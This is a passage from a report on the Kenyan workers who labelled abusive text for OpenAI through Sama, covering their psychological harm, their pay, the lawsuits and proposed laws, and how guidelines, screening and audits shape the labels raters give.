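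Four workers also told Perrigo that managers had blamed bad publicity for the end of the OpenAI work. On 14 February TIME had published an investigation into Sama's content moderation for Facebook. Three days later Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". The timing supports that explanation, but the image pilot was also going wrong that month, and either problem could have been enough to end the work.

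ChatGPT came out in November 2022, eight months after Sama's last delivery. Any labels OpenAI needed after March must have come from somewhere else. OpenAI does not disclose which companies it outsources to, and Perrigo could not find out whether others had worked on the same filter.

### The workers who gave their names

Mathenge, Okinyi and two colleagues, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya, have spoken publicly about the project. Some of them may also be among the four people Perrigo interviewed anonymously, so the two groups together may include fewer than eight people.

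Mathenge had worked in customer service before he joined Sama in 2021. He labelled images for self-driving cars until Sama moved him to the OpenAI project to lead a team. He told TheWrap that he had not been in a position to weigh the risks. It was during the pandemic, and he was glad to have a job at all.

Mathenge's team sat in a secluded part of the office and ended the day with a group call about what they had read. He noticed that people were becoming withdrawn and did not want to come to work. He says he tried to tell Sama's wellness department but found it "very non-committal". At home, when he saw children playing, he imagined them in the passages he had read.

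Okinyi worked on the sexual content team. He developed insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks, and began to avoid people. He had not told his wife what the job involved because he did not want to frighten her. He grew distant from her and his stepdaughter, and in 2022 his wife, who was pregnant, left him. She told him he had changed. She declined to comment to The Wall Street Journal.

Okinyi says Sama's counsellors asked him how his day had been and what his plans were, which was little help after eight hours of reading about abuse. Mathenge thought the counsellor he met was unqualified. If they are right, Sama could truthfully say it provided counselling even though the workers got very little from it.

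Kairu, who labelled violent passages, had nightmares and asked his brother to keep him company at night because he was afraid to go to sleep. When the project ended, Sama offered him a job labelling pictures of cars, but by then his mental health was getting worse, and he wishes someone had asked how he was. Another former worker, Kings Korodi, told Wangari that he had bought antidepressants. The passages about children had affected him most.

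Sama told The Wall Street Journal that its leaders had not known about the psychological effects. That could be true even if Mathenge did report them, since he describes approaching the wellness department and not senior managers.

These accounts can't show how common such problems were among the 50 or so people on the project, because workers who had coped well had less reason to talk to journalists or join a campaign. But the payslips and contracts support important parts of what the workers say about pay.

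Mathenge and Okinyi are also proud of the work. Okinyi compares himself to a soldier taking bullets to protect other people. OpenAI has called its annotation workers' efforts "immensely valuable" to the safety of its systems.

### The petition to parliament

Perrigo reports in a profile of Mathenge that he was among 150 African workers who voted in May 2023 to form the African Content Moderators Union. In the 2024 documentary *Data Workers Organizing*, Mathenge presents conditions at Sama as the reason for the union. On 11 July 2023 he, Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya petitioned Kenya's National Assembly with support from Foxglove, a British legal campaign group.

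They asked for an inquiry into Sama and similar companies, and into whether the Ministry of Labour had protected their workers. According to Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content*, they also wanted Parliament to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work, extend employment law to protect outsourced workers, recognise exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard, and recommend withdrawing the licences of companies that exploited young Kenyans.

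OpenAI told ITWeb Africa that the work was challenging, that people should do it "humanely and willingly", and that the company had its own ethical and wellness standards for annotators. It did not respond to the petitioners' claims that they had developed post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and other illnesses, or that they had received no psychological support during the contract.

Cori Crider, then a director of Foxglove, did not expect the Kenyan government to answer soon. Ten months later, Wangari reported the petitioners' demands but no response from parliament, and no committee appears to have published findings since.

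Kenyan politicians took an interest in Sama mainly as an employer. In April 2024 the chair of the National Assembly's communications committee visited its office, and the committee promised legal reforms to win Kenya more outsourcing business (Adar, 2024, *ICT committee wants digital reforms, in talks over BPO market opportunity*). According to tech workers whose case the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes, Kenya's president said in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits.

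By April 2026 the Senate had passed a bill that, according to The Oversight Lab, would give technology companies immunity when they violate people's rights, which is nearly the opposite of what the petitioners had asked for.

An inquiry into Sama would now involve a company that is closing. Sama lost its later work for Meta in April 2026, and in November *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the company was winding down and selling its assets.

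### Whether the jobs were worth having

Some Kenyans thought that the criticism of OpenAI went too far. A commentator living in Kenya argued in Gript, an Irish news site, that the lowest-paid workers would have taken home just under 40,000 shillings (around $300) a month, enough to support one person or even a young family. Their pay would have been somewhat lower according to Perrigo's figures, about $240 a month in basic salary and bonus before any commission.

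The commentator also argued that somebody has to label this material, just as somebody has to maintain the sewers. Poorer countries have long taken on work that richer ones send abroad, and some have used it to build more valuable industries. The commentator thought Sama could probably have paid more, and was troubled by the gap between its workers' wages and those of OpenAI's American staff, but saw no simple villain. The commentator also doubted that any wage for such work could be fair.

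This is a better answer to the complaints about pay than to those about warnings and counselling. Much like the petitioners, the commentator thought that workers should have proper training and easy access to therapy, and that somebody should have investigated the claim that Sama had denied them counselling.

The government has also seen jobs like these as worth having. Fairwork (2025), a research project that assesses working conditions, describes a policy of helping outsourcing companies such as Sama grow, as part of Kenya's image as the "Silicon Savannah". Rowe found that the jobs also appealed to workers. Mathenge called the job at Sama "our first, ideal job", for young graduates in a country with few openings.

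Some workers wanted to keep the OpenAI project. One worker told Perrigo that when managers said they were ending it to protect employees from disturbing material, the team replied that they relied on the work to provide for their families. Most of the workers moved to other projects at Sama without the $70 monthly bonus, and the rest lost their jobs.

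## Pay, psychological harm and legal protection in data work

Most of the recent evidence about working conditions comes from people who labelled data or moderated posts for Meta, because many of them have sued or spoken to reporters. Outsiders know less about raters who compare chatbot answers. Outsourcing firms and platforms often supply both kinds of work, so complaints about pay and job security probably apply to both, but complaints about trauma depend much more on what a worker has to look at.

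### Salaries, per-task pay and secrecy

Grace (a pseudonym), the night-shift worker Arends interviewed, had worked at Sama for more than a decade. She earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings a month before tax, about $230. Over 22 eight-hour shifts, that is about $1.30 an hour, less than the minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist at the time of the OpenAI project. As an employee, though, she had a regular salary and access to on-site counsellors.

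Meta's tracking system even recorded one worker's bathroom breaks. Kings Korodi, who now helps run an advocacy group for African tech workers, told Arends that accuracy scores and automated task allocation also affect how much workers earn and whether they keep their jobs. Employment contracts don't always provide the usual benefits. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) describes contracts without sick leave and employees who work unpaid overtime in the hope of being kept on. The document is a call to action, not a study.

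People paid per task can also lose their income suddenly. In August 2026 news broke that Amazon would close Mechanical Turk on 30 September. The platform had supplied most of Anthropic's early comparisons. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes relying on it as a full-time job after an illness made working from home necessary. Amazon and its supporters had long argued that the platform was never meant to provide full-time work. Kauffman replies that people with disabilities and caring duties often had no real alternative.

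Non-disclosure agreements make these conditions harder to check. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' organisation, is campaigning against the strictest agreements. Grace says that after journalists exposed one of Sama's projects for Meta, managers started looking for whoever had talked to the journalists. She recalls the warning as "if we find you, we are going to deal with you".

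### Why Sama cut more than 1,000 jobs

That project involved footage from Meta's smart glasses. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, working with Kenyan journalists, revealed that Sama's workers were labelling wearers' recordings. According to HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026), some of the recordings showed people in the bathroom, their bank cards or pornography. On 31 March Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed an investigation. On 16 April Sama gave 1,108 people in Nairobi notice of redundancy.

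In TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026), Sama's country lead, Annepeace Alwala, offered the explanation that "client programmes evolve". The company said it had tried and failed to change Meta's mind. According to LiFO (2026), a Greek outlet drawing on the Guardian, Meta said it had ended the relationship because Sama did not meet its standards, and that people review users' footage only with the users' consent.

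Grace says managers told the workers that the exposé was the cause. She says Meta emptied the task queues around midnight on the day the exposé appeared. In *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, the labour rights group Equidem emphasises the lawsuits against Meta more and accuses the company of withdrawing to avoid accountability.

If Grace is right about the queues, the exposé is the better explanation, because Meta kept giving Sama other work for four years after former moderators began suing Meta in 2022. Meta's account could still be true, since Meta might have regarded either the leak or the handling of private footage as a failure to meet its standards.

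The Oversight Lab, which represents many of the workers, said the workers had only six days' warning and were considering legal action. Sama said it was complying with the section of Kenya's Employment Act that governs redundancies. Mechanical Turk's workers, who were not employees, had about five weeks' warning.

The companies also defended their treatment of workers. The Standard's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (2026) quotes Sama as saying that its staff received living wages, full medical benefits and counselling from licensed practitioners. Grace agrees that counsellors were available, but says they were "the same people that were hanging out with the top management during lunch". Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that Sama previously said it paid four times the local minimum wage.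 That is hard to reconcile with Grace's salary, although Sama may have been referring to other jobs.

Such mass redundancies also happen in richer countries. AFP's *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* reports that 2,062 workers in Barcelona lost their jobs in 2025 after Meta ended a contract with the Canadian firm Telus. A minority union told the court that more than half of them had already begun legal action over unequal pay. Meta's lawyer called its relationship with the Spanish subsidiary "purely commercial". The main difference from Nairobi is that the larger Spanish unions had negotiated a redundancy package.

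### How strong the evidence of psychological harm is

Doctors' diagnoses, questionnaire scores and workers' own descriptions are different kinds of evidence, though news reports often treat them alike. The doctors' diagnoses are of people who moderated Facebook posts. In December 2024 the Guardian and CNN reported on medical assessments filed in the moderators' case in Nairobi. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had assessed 144 of the 185 moderators then in the case and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), anxiety and depression. He classed the PTSD as severe or worse in 81% of those he assessed, in most cases at least a year after they had left the job.

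A senior psychiatrist made these diagnoses, and they are too common in this group to dismiss. Even if none of the 41 claimants who were not assessed had severe PTSD, the rate among all claimants would still be about 63%. But the claimants were already suing over their mental health, they volunteered for assessment, and there was no comparison group of similar people who had done other work. The assessments are good evidence that many of the claimants are ill, but not of how common such illness is among moderators in general. The court has yet to decide whether the job caused the claimants' illness.

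Peer-reviewed research on moderators gives lower figures. *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Spence and colleagues, 2024) found moderate to severe psychological distress in just over a quarter of the moderators surveyed. Moderators who more frequently saw distressing material reported more distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma, as one would expect if the material causes the harm. Supportive colleagues seemed to help. The researchers surveyed people only once, so they can't rule out other causes, and a high questionnaire score is not a diagnosis. Surveys like this may also miss the worst-affected moderators if they have already left the job.

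The evidence on psychological harm to data workers is mostly self-reported. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 moderators and data labellers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, and recorded about 60 incidents of psychological harm, including panic attacks and depression. Groups like Equidem often find interviewees through worker networks, which are more likely to reach people with complaints. The report also combines moderators with labellers, which makes it difficult to tell how labellers fared.

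Michael Geoffrey Asia, secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, told Koebler that he spent eight hours a day annotating pornography, then worked a second job writing sexual messages to strangers while posing as a chatbot. He described insomnia, PTSD and a loss of sexual feeling that damaged his marriage. His account is detailed and believable, but few chatbot raters do either job.

How much of this applies to chatbot work depends on the task. The Sama workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI perhaps had the job most similar to moderation, and they describe similar symptoms, but they read passages rather than watching videos. A rater who ranks answers to homework questions has little in common with either group. Anthropic reported that people who spent hours provoking its early models into harmful answers mostly enjoyed the work. They could choose their own topics, unlike workers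 assigned to a queue of abuse descriptions.

### The cases against Meta

Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued both companies in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union-busting. In March 2023 more than 180 other moderators sued after Meta closed the moderation hub. They said the companies had dismissed them unfairly, and that Meta had told Majorel, its next contractor, not to hire them. (Sources give slightly different numbers of claimants, from 183 to 187.)

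Meta replied that it did no business in Kenya and that the moderators were not its employees. The labour court rejected both arguments at an early stage, according to Nothias, a New York University researcher who has followed the litigation. One judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. If that reasoning survives a full trial, it could matter for raters too, since Grace also worked entirely in Meta's software and labs often have raters use the labs' own tools.

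In June 2023 the labour court also issued interim orders requiring Sama to keep paying the moderators and Facebook to provide medical and psychological care. Settlement talks then failed. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that Kenyan courts could hear the claims against Meta. But it refused to keep the moderators on the payroll in the meantime, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*.

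Since then the case has moved slowly. The labour court postponed rulings due on 12 February 2026. In allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026), one claimant, Naftali Wambalo, said the delays were adding to the harm. In April the court ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to face cross-examination about a statement she had made for the company. This was a procedural order, although allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* presents it as a victory. A claimant said at the time that they were still getting no mental health care.

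The most recent reported hearing took place on 19 October 2026. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) notes that the court had not yet made findings on the moderators' claims. More than four years after Motaung sued, the judges have decided where the case can be heard but have not ruled on whether Meta or Sama did anything wrong.

In August 2026, another 30 former moderators sued for Sh3.6 billion, or about 120 million shillings ($920,000) each, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. In November, The Standard's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reported that more than 100 former workers were seeking accountability from Meta and Sama. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, links the renewed pressure to a statement by The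 Oversight Lab, which wants compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It is unclear whether these workers have filed a new claim, and many may already be part of the older case.

The $1.6 billion that reports often say the moderators are demanding is probably from a different lawsuit. Nothias links the figure to a case in which two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group accuse Facebook of spreading hatred during the war in Tigray and want a fund for victims. The amount also seems too high for the moderators' case, since dividing it among 184 moderators would give each $8.7 million, over nine times what the 30 newer claimants are asking for.

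Sama is winding down and, according to Perrigo, blames the lawsuits for this. Its former workers might therefore not get much money from it even if they win, so their claim against Meta has become more important.

### Rules under discussion

Two months after the Court of Appeal's ruling, Kenya's government put forward the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, which could block future claims of this kind. SOMO's *Kenya: the human cost of Big Tech's power* quotes a provision that makes the outsourcing company responsible for "any claim raised by an employee in relation to the contract of service". SOMO concludes that workers could still sue a company like Sama, but not its client.

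Fairwork says instead that the bill could limit the liability of the outsourcing firms themselves. President William Ruto also seemed to think it would help them, since he promised Sama in December 2024 that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". The wording SOMO quotes better supports SOMO's reading, under which someone in Grace's position would have a claim only against a company that is selling its assets.

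In July 2026 Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, presented a bill, apparently the same one, as a benefit to workers. He told lawmakers that it would recognise remote workers at outsourcing firms as employees, according to allAfrica's *Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers* (2026). Legal recognition could help people who now have no written contract. But Kipruto reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that gig workers wanted three clauses changed because they thought the bill favoured foreign investors.

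Kenya's technology ministry has proposed a policy to protect AI workers. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya sets standards for AI workers* describes a duty of care that would require employers to limit prolonged exposure to disturbing material and provide mental health services. Workers would get written contracts and a grievance procedure. The policy would also hold the foreign companies that commission the work accountable, and would compare pay for data annotation, moderation and AI evaluation with international rates. The government is still writing the guidelines, according to Mwanaspoti's *AI giants face new minimum pay, mental healthcare rule in Kenya*.

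A separate Artificial Intelligence Bill is before Kenya's Senate. *Kenya's AI Bill Must Put Workers at the Centre*, an opinion article in the newspaper The Standard, objects that the bill regulates AI systems but gives data annotators no enforceable labour rights, and that it reserves no seat for workers on its advisory committee.

International rules may protect some raters whom national law does not. The International Labour Organization (ILO) has adopted Convention 193 on the platform economy. In TV47's *Inadequate legal framework exposing millions of Kenyans in digital economy*, Kenyan labour experts welcomed it as the first international standard to recognise algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and score work. The convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and it will probably help people who get tasks through a platform such as Outlier more than those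 on an outsourcing firm's payroll.

The European Union's directive on platform work, which member states had to turn into national law by 2 December 2026, restricts automated monitoring and makes it easier for platform workers to claim the rights of employees. It covers only work done in the EU, so it could help a rater working in Lisbon but not one in Nairobi.

### What workers ask for, and the argument about jobs

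The Data Labelers Association asks for better pay and benefits, better mental health services and an end to harsh secrecy agreements. The Standard (2026) reported during the ILO's conference that June that the association was also among the groups that called for an international convention on platform work. Its president, Joan Kinyua, told Arends that she would not have the same complaints if Meta employed her directly. She expects she would then be well paid and protected from harm.

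Meta says it already requires contractors to pay above the industry standard in each market and provide on-site support from trained practitioners. This answers only part of the complaint, since an industry standard can be low. The ministry's plan to benchmark pay against international rates would be more demanding.

The government has replied mainly by pointing to jobs. Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader who drafted the Business Laws bill, said that outsourcing employed thousands of Kenyans and could employ millions, and that the industry had asked for this change. Ruto said Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda because of the lawsuits. Officials also celebrated a promise by ADEC Innovations, an outsourcing company based in the Philippines, to invest $10 million and create 2,000 jobs.

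They have some reason to worry. A media investigation cited by SOMO reported that Meta's moderation work moved to Ghana after the moderators sued. Mercy Mutemi, the lawyer who leads The Oversight Lab, believes other governments took this as a warning. The Oversight Lab is challenging the bill in court for lack of public consultation, and calls the way it came about "legislative capture". Meta denies lobbying for the bill. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) argues that the government, eager for outsourcing jobs, has effectively taken Meta's side.

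Meta ended its contract with Sama in 2026 even though the Senate had passed the bill by April, which weakens the argument that legal protection for companies keeps jobs in the country. A defender of the bill could answer that it was not yet law, or that more companies would have left without it. But a country that depends on a few large clients can lose a thousand jobs in a week for reasons unrelated to labour law, such as a newspaper story about smart glasses.

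### Whether pay and quotas change the labels

Better working conditions would be worth having even if they made no difference to chatbots. The best experiments on whether they also affect the labels used ordinary online tasks rather than safety work.

Higher pay does not always improve the quality of data work. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, paid people on Mechanical Turk different amounts to put traffic-camera images in order. Those who earned more did more tasks but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others. Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015) found that higher pay did not improve data quality among American workers on the platform, but did among workers in India. Results from American raters may therefore not apply to raters in places like Nairobi or Manila.

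What raters are paid for may matter more than how much they are paid. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 ways of motivating people to answer questions about a website. The most accurate answers came from schemes that tied money to thinking about how others would respond. This works well for questions with a right answer, but when raters judge whether something is inappropriate, it gives them a reason to report what they expect the majority to say, even if they disagree. A rater with unusual knowledge of child abuse might then keep quiet about a warning sign that the others would miss.

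Quotas limit how much of each passage a rater can read. Sama's workers on the OpenAI project reported quotas of up to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which leaves a little over two minutes per passage. An adult reading 240 words a minute needs about four minutes for 1,000 words, so anyone who met the highest quota must have skimmed the longest passages.

Fast work can still produce good labels. Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, had workers react to images that flashed past in a fraction of a second. The workers made many mistakes, but combining their responses produced accurate labels up to ten times faster than usual. The method depends on workers making different mistakes. Raters who skim a teacher's lesson on grooming may all wrongly flag it because of the same alarming words, and combining their labels would not correct the error.

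Fear of rejection could make raters more cautious or less, depending on which mistakes cost them money. On Mechanical Turk a client could reject work and refuse to pay for it, and McInnis and colleagues (2016), in *Taking a HIT*, describe workers who avoided tasks where they thought this was likely. A rater who can't choose tasks can only adjust the answers. Suppose the rater believes with probability p that a passage breaks the rules, loses an amount m for missing a real violation, and loses f for flagging a harmless passage. Flagging is then the safer choice whenever

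$$p > \frac{f}{f+m}$$

If the penalties for a miss and a false alarm are equal, the rater should flag anything more likely than not to be a violation. If the penalty for a miss is four times as large, the rater should flag anything with more than a 20% chance of being one. Two raters with identical moral views would label the teacher's lesson differently if their employers penalised different errors. This is a calculation about incentives, which the experiments above did not test on abusive text.

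Raters under pressure can also save time by having AI do the work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that between 33% and 46% of the crowd workers they had hired to summarise research abstracts used a language model to do it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reported that contractors on ChatGPT projects lost their places for using AI to complete evaluation tasks, and that project rules ban even Grammarly, a writing aid. If several raters give the same question to the same chatbot, their agreement is very little evidence of what any of them thinks.

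## How instructions and screening limit a rater's own judgement

Companies that hire raters usually want them to apply the company's rules, even when they disagree with them. To encourage this, a company can choose raters who already judge much as its researchers do, write detailed guidelines, and check finished labels against its own staff's answers. A rater's background can affect the labels only where these controls fail or don't settle a case.

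### Applying a rule or recording an opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish labelling tasks with two different aims, prescriptive and descriptive, in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In a prescriptive task, raters apply one rule as consistently as they can. In a descriptive task, they give their own opinions so that researchers can learn how opinions vary. A social media company that trains a filter to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels.

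Suppose six raters in ten accept the teacher's lesson on grooming and four flag it. If the guidelines permit educational material, either the four made a mistake or the guidelines were unclear, and the company should fix whichever it was. In that case, a rater's background is just a source of noise. In a descriptive task, the six-to-four split is the result. If the four all grew up in the same country, that is useful information, which a majority vote would discard.

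With descriptive labels, researchers can't easily tell a real difference of opinion from carelessness, and they need many raters per text to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected opinions from 641 people but covered only 15 texts.

They also ran an experiment in which 60 people, split at random into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

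| What raters were asked to apply | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Their personal feeling about the post | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

Here P̄ is the observed agreement and P̄ₑ is the agreement expected if raters had assigned the same mix of labels at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By these figures, chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement in the personal-feeling group, so the observed 73.9% is only about 7 percentage points above chance.

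Raters given the short definition disagreed about as much as those giving their own opinion, and on broadly the same posts. A company that tells raters to follow its criteria but explains them in only a sentence or two will probably get the raters' own opinions anyway. Raters given the detailed guidelines were much more consistent, though the experiment was small and covered only hate speech. It also didn't test whether the guidelines were good, since raters can apply a bad rule consistently.

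Preference comparisons for chatbots often fall somewhere between collecting raters' own opinions and having them apply a rule. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters pages of instructions that ended by telling them to use their "best judgment". In a separate task on toxic text, it told raters to give a middling score to anything that "could be considered toxic by some people". A rater who found a passage harmless but expected others to object should have given it that score. The score would then reflect the rater's guess about other people's opinions, rather than the rater's own opinion or a rule.

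### Choosing raters who agree with the researchers

OpenAI tested candidates before hiring them to train InstructGPT. Its researchers first labelled a set of prompts and answers as sensitive or not, counting anything that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as sexual, violent or political text. They then measured how often each candidate agreed with these labels and with the researchers' rankings of answers. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. The cut-offs were 75% agreement on both the labels and the rankings, and a score of 6 for the replies. But Ouyang and colleagues describe these as soft limits and say the final choice was subjective.

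OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. This could bring in people who know a group well without asking whether they belong to it, but also people who are confident but lack that knowledge.

A test like this can penalise a candidate for noticing something the researchers missed. An Indian candidate might lose a mark for flagging a joke about caste if the answer key was written by an American researcher who thought the joke was harmless. OpenAI chose candidates using anonymised results, which helps to prevent prejudice but would also have made it hard to notice if people from some countries failed more often.

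The 75% cut-off still allowed substantial disagreement. Two candidates who each matched the researchers on 75% of yes-or-no flags could match each other on as few as half, if they disagreed with the researchers on different items. Once hired, the screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group that OpenAI recruited from the same vendors to help evaluate the model, without screening, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%.

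Screening may still have had an effect. Only about 7% of the prompts in the ranking data contained sensitive content, so the overall agreement rate mostly reflects ordinary requests. Screening could have made raters much more alike on sensitive text without changing that rate. Confusing instructions probably don't explain the disagreement, since all 19 raters who answered OpenAI's survey said it was clear what they were supposed to do. Even OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time when they compared summaries for an earlier project.

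The researchers continued to steer the raters' judgements after hiring them. They wrote the instructions, rewrote them when they proved confusing, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, where one answer could settle a case for everyone who read it. OpenAI kept the team small partly to make such close contact possible.

### Calibration sessions and audits

OpenAI used a more formal system for its moderation classifier. Markov and colleagues found that vague instructions made raters rely on their own judgement, and that the resulting inconsistent labels interfered with the classifier's training. OpenAI therefore held regular calibration sessions to discuss ambiguous texts and cases where the outside raters disagreed with its internal auditors. It used these discussions to add examples and sharpen definitions, so a rater's objection could change a rule if OpenAI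 agreed.

The company also audited the labels. Plain agreement with an auditor would have been a poor measure. Only 0.09% of randomly chosen texts involved self-harm, so a rater who never flagged self-harm would agree with the auditor more than 99.9% of the time. OpenAI instead picked 20 texts for each category: ten that raters had labelled as undesired, and ten that the classifier thought more likely than not to be undesired. It then calculated an F1 score:

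$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of texts that both the rater and the auditor flagged, FP the number only the rater flagged, and FN the number only the auditor flagged. Suppose both flag 11 texts, the rater alone flags three others, and the auditor alone flags two. The score is 22/27, or about 0.81. OpenAI could see from separate scores for each category where raters needed more training.

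The formula assumes the auditor is always right. If one of the three supposed false alarms contained teenage slang for self-harm that a young rater recognised and the auditor didn't, counting the rater's label as correct would raise the score to about 0.86. The rater could explain the slang at a calibration session, but until then their correct label would count as an error.

OpenAI also checked for labels that didn't fit the rest of its training data. It periodically split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model predict the labels in the other half. The system flagged texts where the prediction disagreed with the existing label, and auditors examined a random sample of them. If more than 30% of the labels in the sample were wrong, raters relabelled all the flagged texts. The 30% threshold applied only to these texts, not to the whole dataset.

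This method is good at finding unusual labels, including those from a rater who sees a subject differently from everyone else. It is much worse at finding mistakes that most raters share, because both models would learn them and few of those labels would look suspicious.

OpenAI's current projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document that Cox (2026) obtained for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Some contractors review the others' work. The leaked instructions focus on catching people who use AI, and they tell reviewers not to explain what made them suspicious, because that would help people hide their AI use.

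Guidelines don't limit raters who ignore them. One contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either picked answers at random or deliberately chose the worst. Comparing raters' choices would expose random picking fairly quickly. Someone who picks randomly between two answers will agree with another rater about half the time, while InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time. Over 100 shared comparisons, that gap is too large to be chance. But a lab can make this check only if it pays several people to judge the same answers, which OpenAI mostly did not do for InstructGPT.

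### A question with no recorded answer

In March 2022, a Sama worker trying to follow the rules asked OpenAI whether to label a sexually explicit story as sexual violence. One character clearly did not consent at the start, but the lack of consent became less clear later in the story. Perrigo found no reply in the document that recorded her question, and OpenAI declined to comment.

She had to decide whether the label should describe the whole passage or its worst part. If it described the whole passage, she also had to decide whether the character's later behaviour changed what had happened earlier. A lawyer would probably say it didn't, because consent given afterwards does not make an assault lawful. A reader who judged the story by how it ended might disagree. Raters could also differ on whether fiction should get the same label as a factual account.

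OpenAI's published taxonomy resolves part of this. It has a subcategory for sexual acts that could be illegal in real life, and the opening of the story seems to qualify. But the worker may have had different definitions, and she was asking about violence, which is a separate category in the taxonomy. Violence is defined there as physical, but it is unclear whether every non-consensual act counts.

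The choice might have made little difference to the classifier, because the version that Markov and colleagues describe doesn't predict the illegal-acts subcategory separately. It would have learned that the story was sexual content either way, and her answer would mainly have affected whether the story also counted as violence.

Without a reply, she could follow her own view, ask a team leader, or guess what OpenAI wanted. Two workers with different ideas about consent might have labelled similar stories differently, and both could reasonably have believed they were following the instructions. A reply would have settled how to label this story, but OpenAI would have had to add the answer to the guidelines for the whole team to apply it to later ones.

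### What more recent guidelines leave open

Many of the guidelines made public since then were leaked. Futurism describes a safety document from the data vendor Surge AI, last updated in July 2024, which the magazine Inc. uncovered. According to the document, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda, but may tell a joke about them if it isn't insulting or likely to put them at risk. It should not answer someone who asks how to break into an office building, but may describe in general terms how intruders avoid security.

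The essay is an easy case. For the joke, the rater must decide what is insulting, which people disagree about even within the group the joke concerns. For the burglary example, the rater must decide how much detail is too much. Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and only for internal research, so it can't show what rules any particular chatbot's raters followed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, similarly complains that many of the examples OpenAI added to its public rules this autumn have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they do little to show what should happen in a hard case. This applies to raters' guidelines too. OpenAI's calibration sessions were more useful in this respect because they started from cases that people had disagreed about.

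In OpenAI's recent Project Lily, raters have detailed instructions but still need to use judgement. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and summarise what the user wanted. Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* reports that they also compare four possible replies, score each from 1 to 7, and note at least three ways the replies match or depart from the behaviour OpenAI wants.

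Some of the rules are easy to apply. ChatGPT may say that it found information, but may not claim to have been a chef or to know how the user feels, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Other rules are vaguer. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) quotes a guide that says an excellent reply should be "appropriately warm", and people from different cultures could easily disagree about how warm that is. A reviewer also complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves.

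These contractors have less discretion on safety. The guide tells them to escalate tasks with potential safety concerns, so a rater who was unsure about the teacher's request might pass it on without deciding. Ordinary raters therefore have less influence on borderline cases, although they still have to recognise a concern. Cox does not report who decides the escalated cases.

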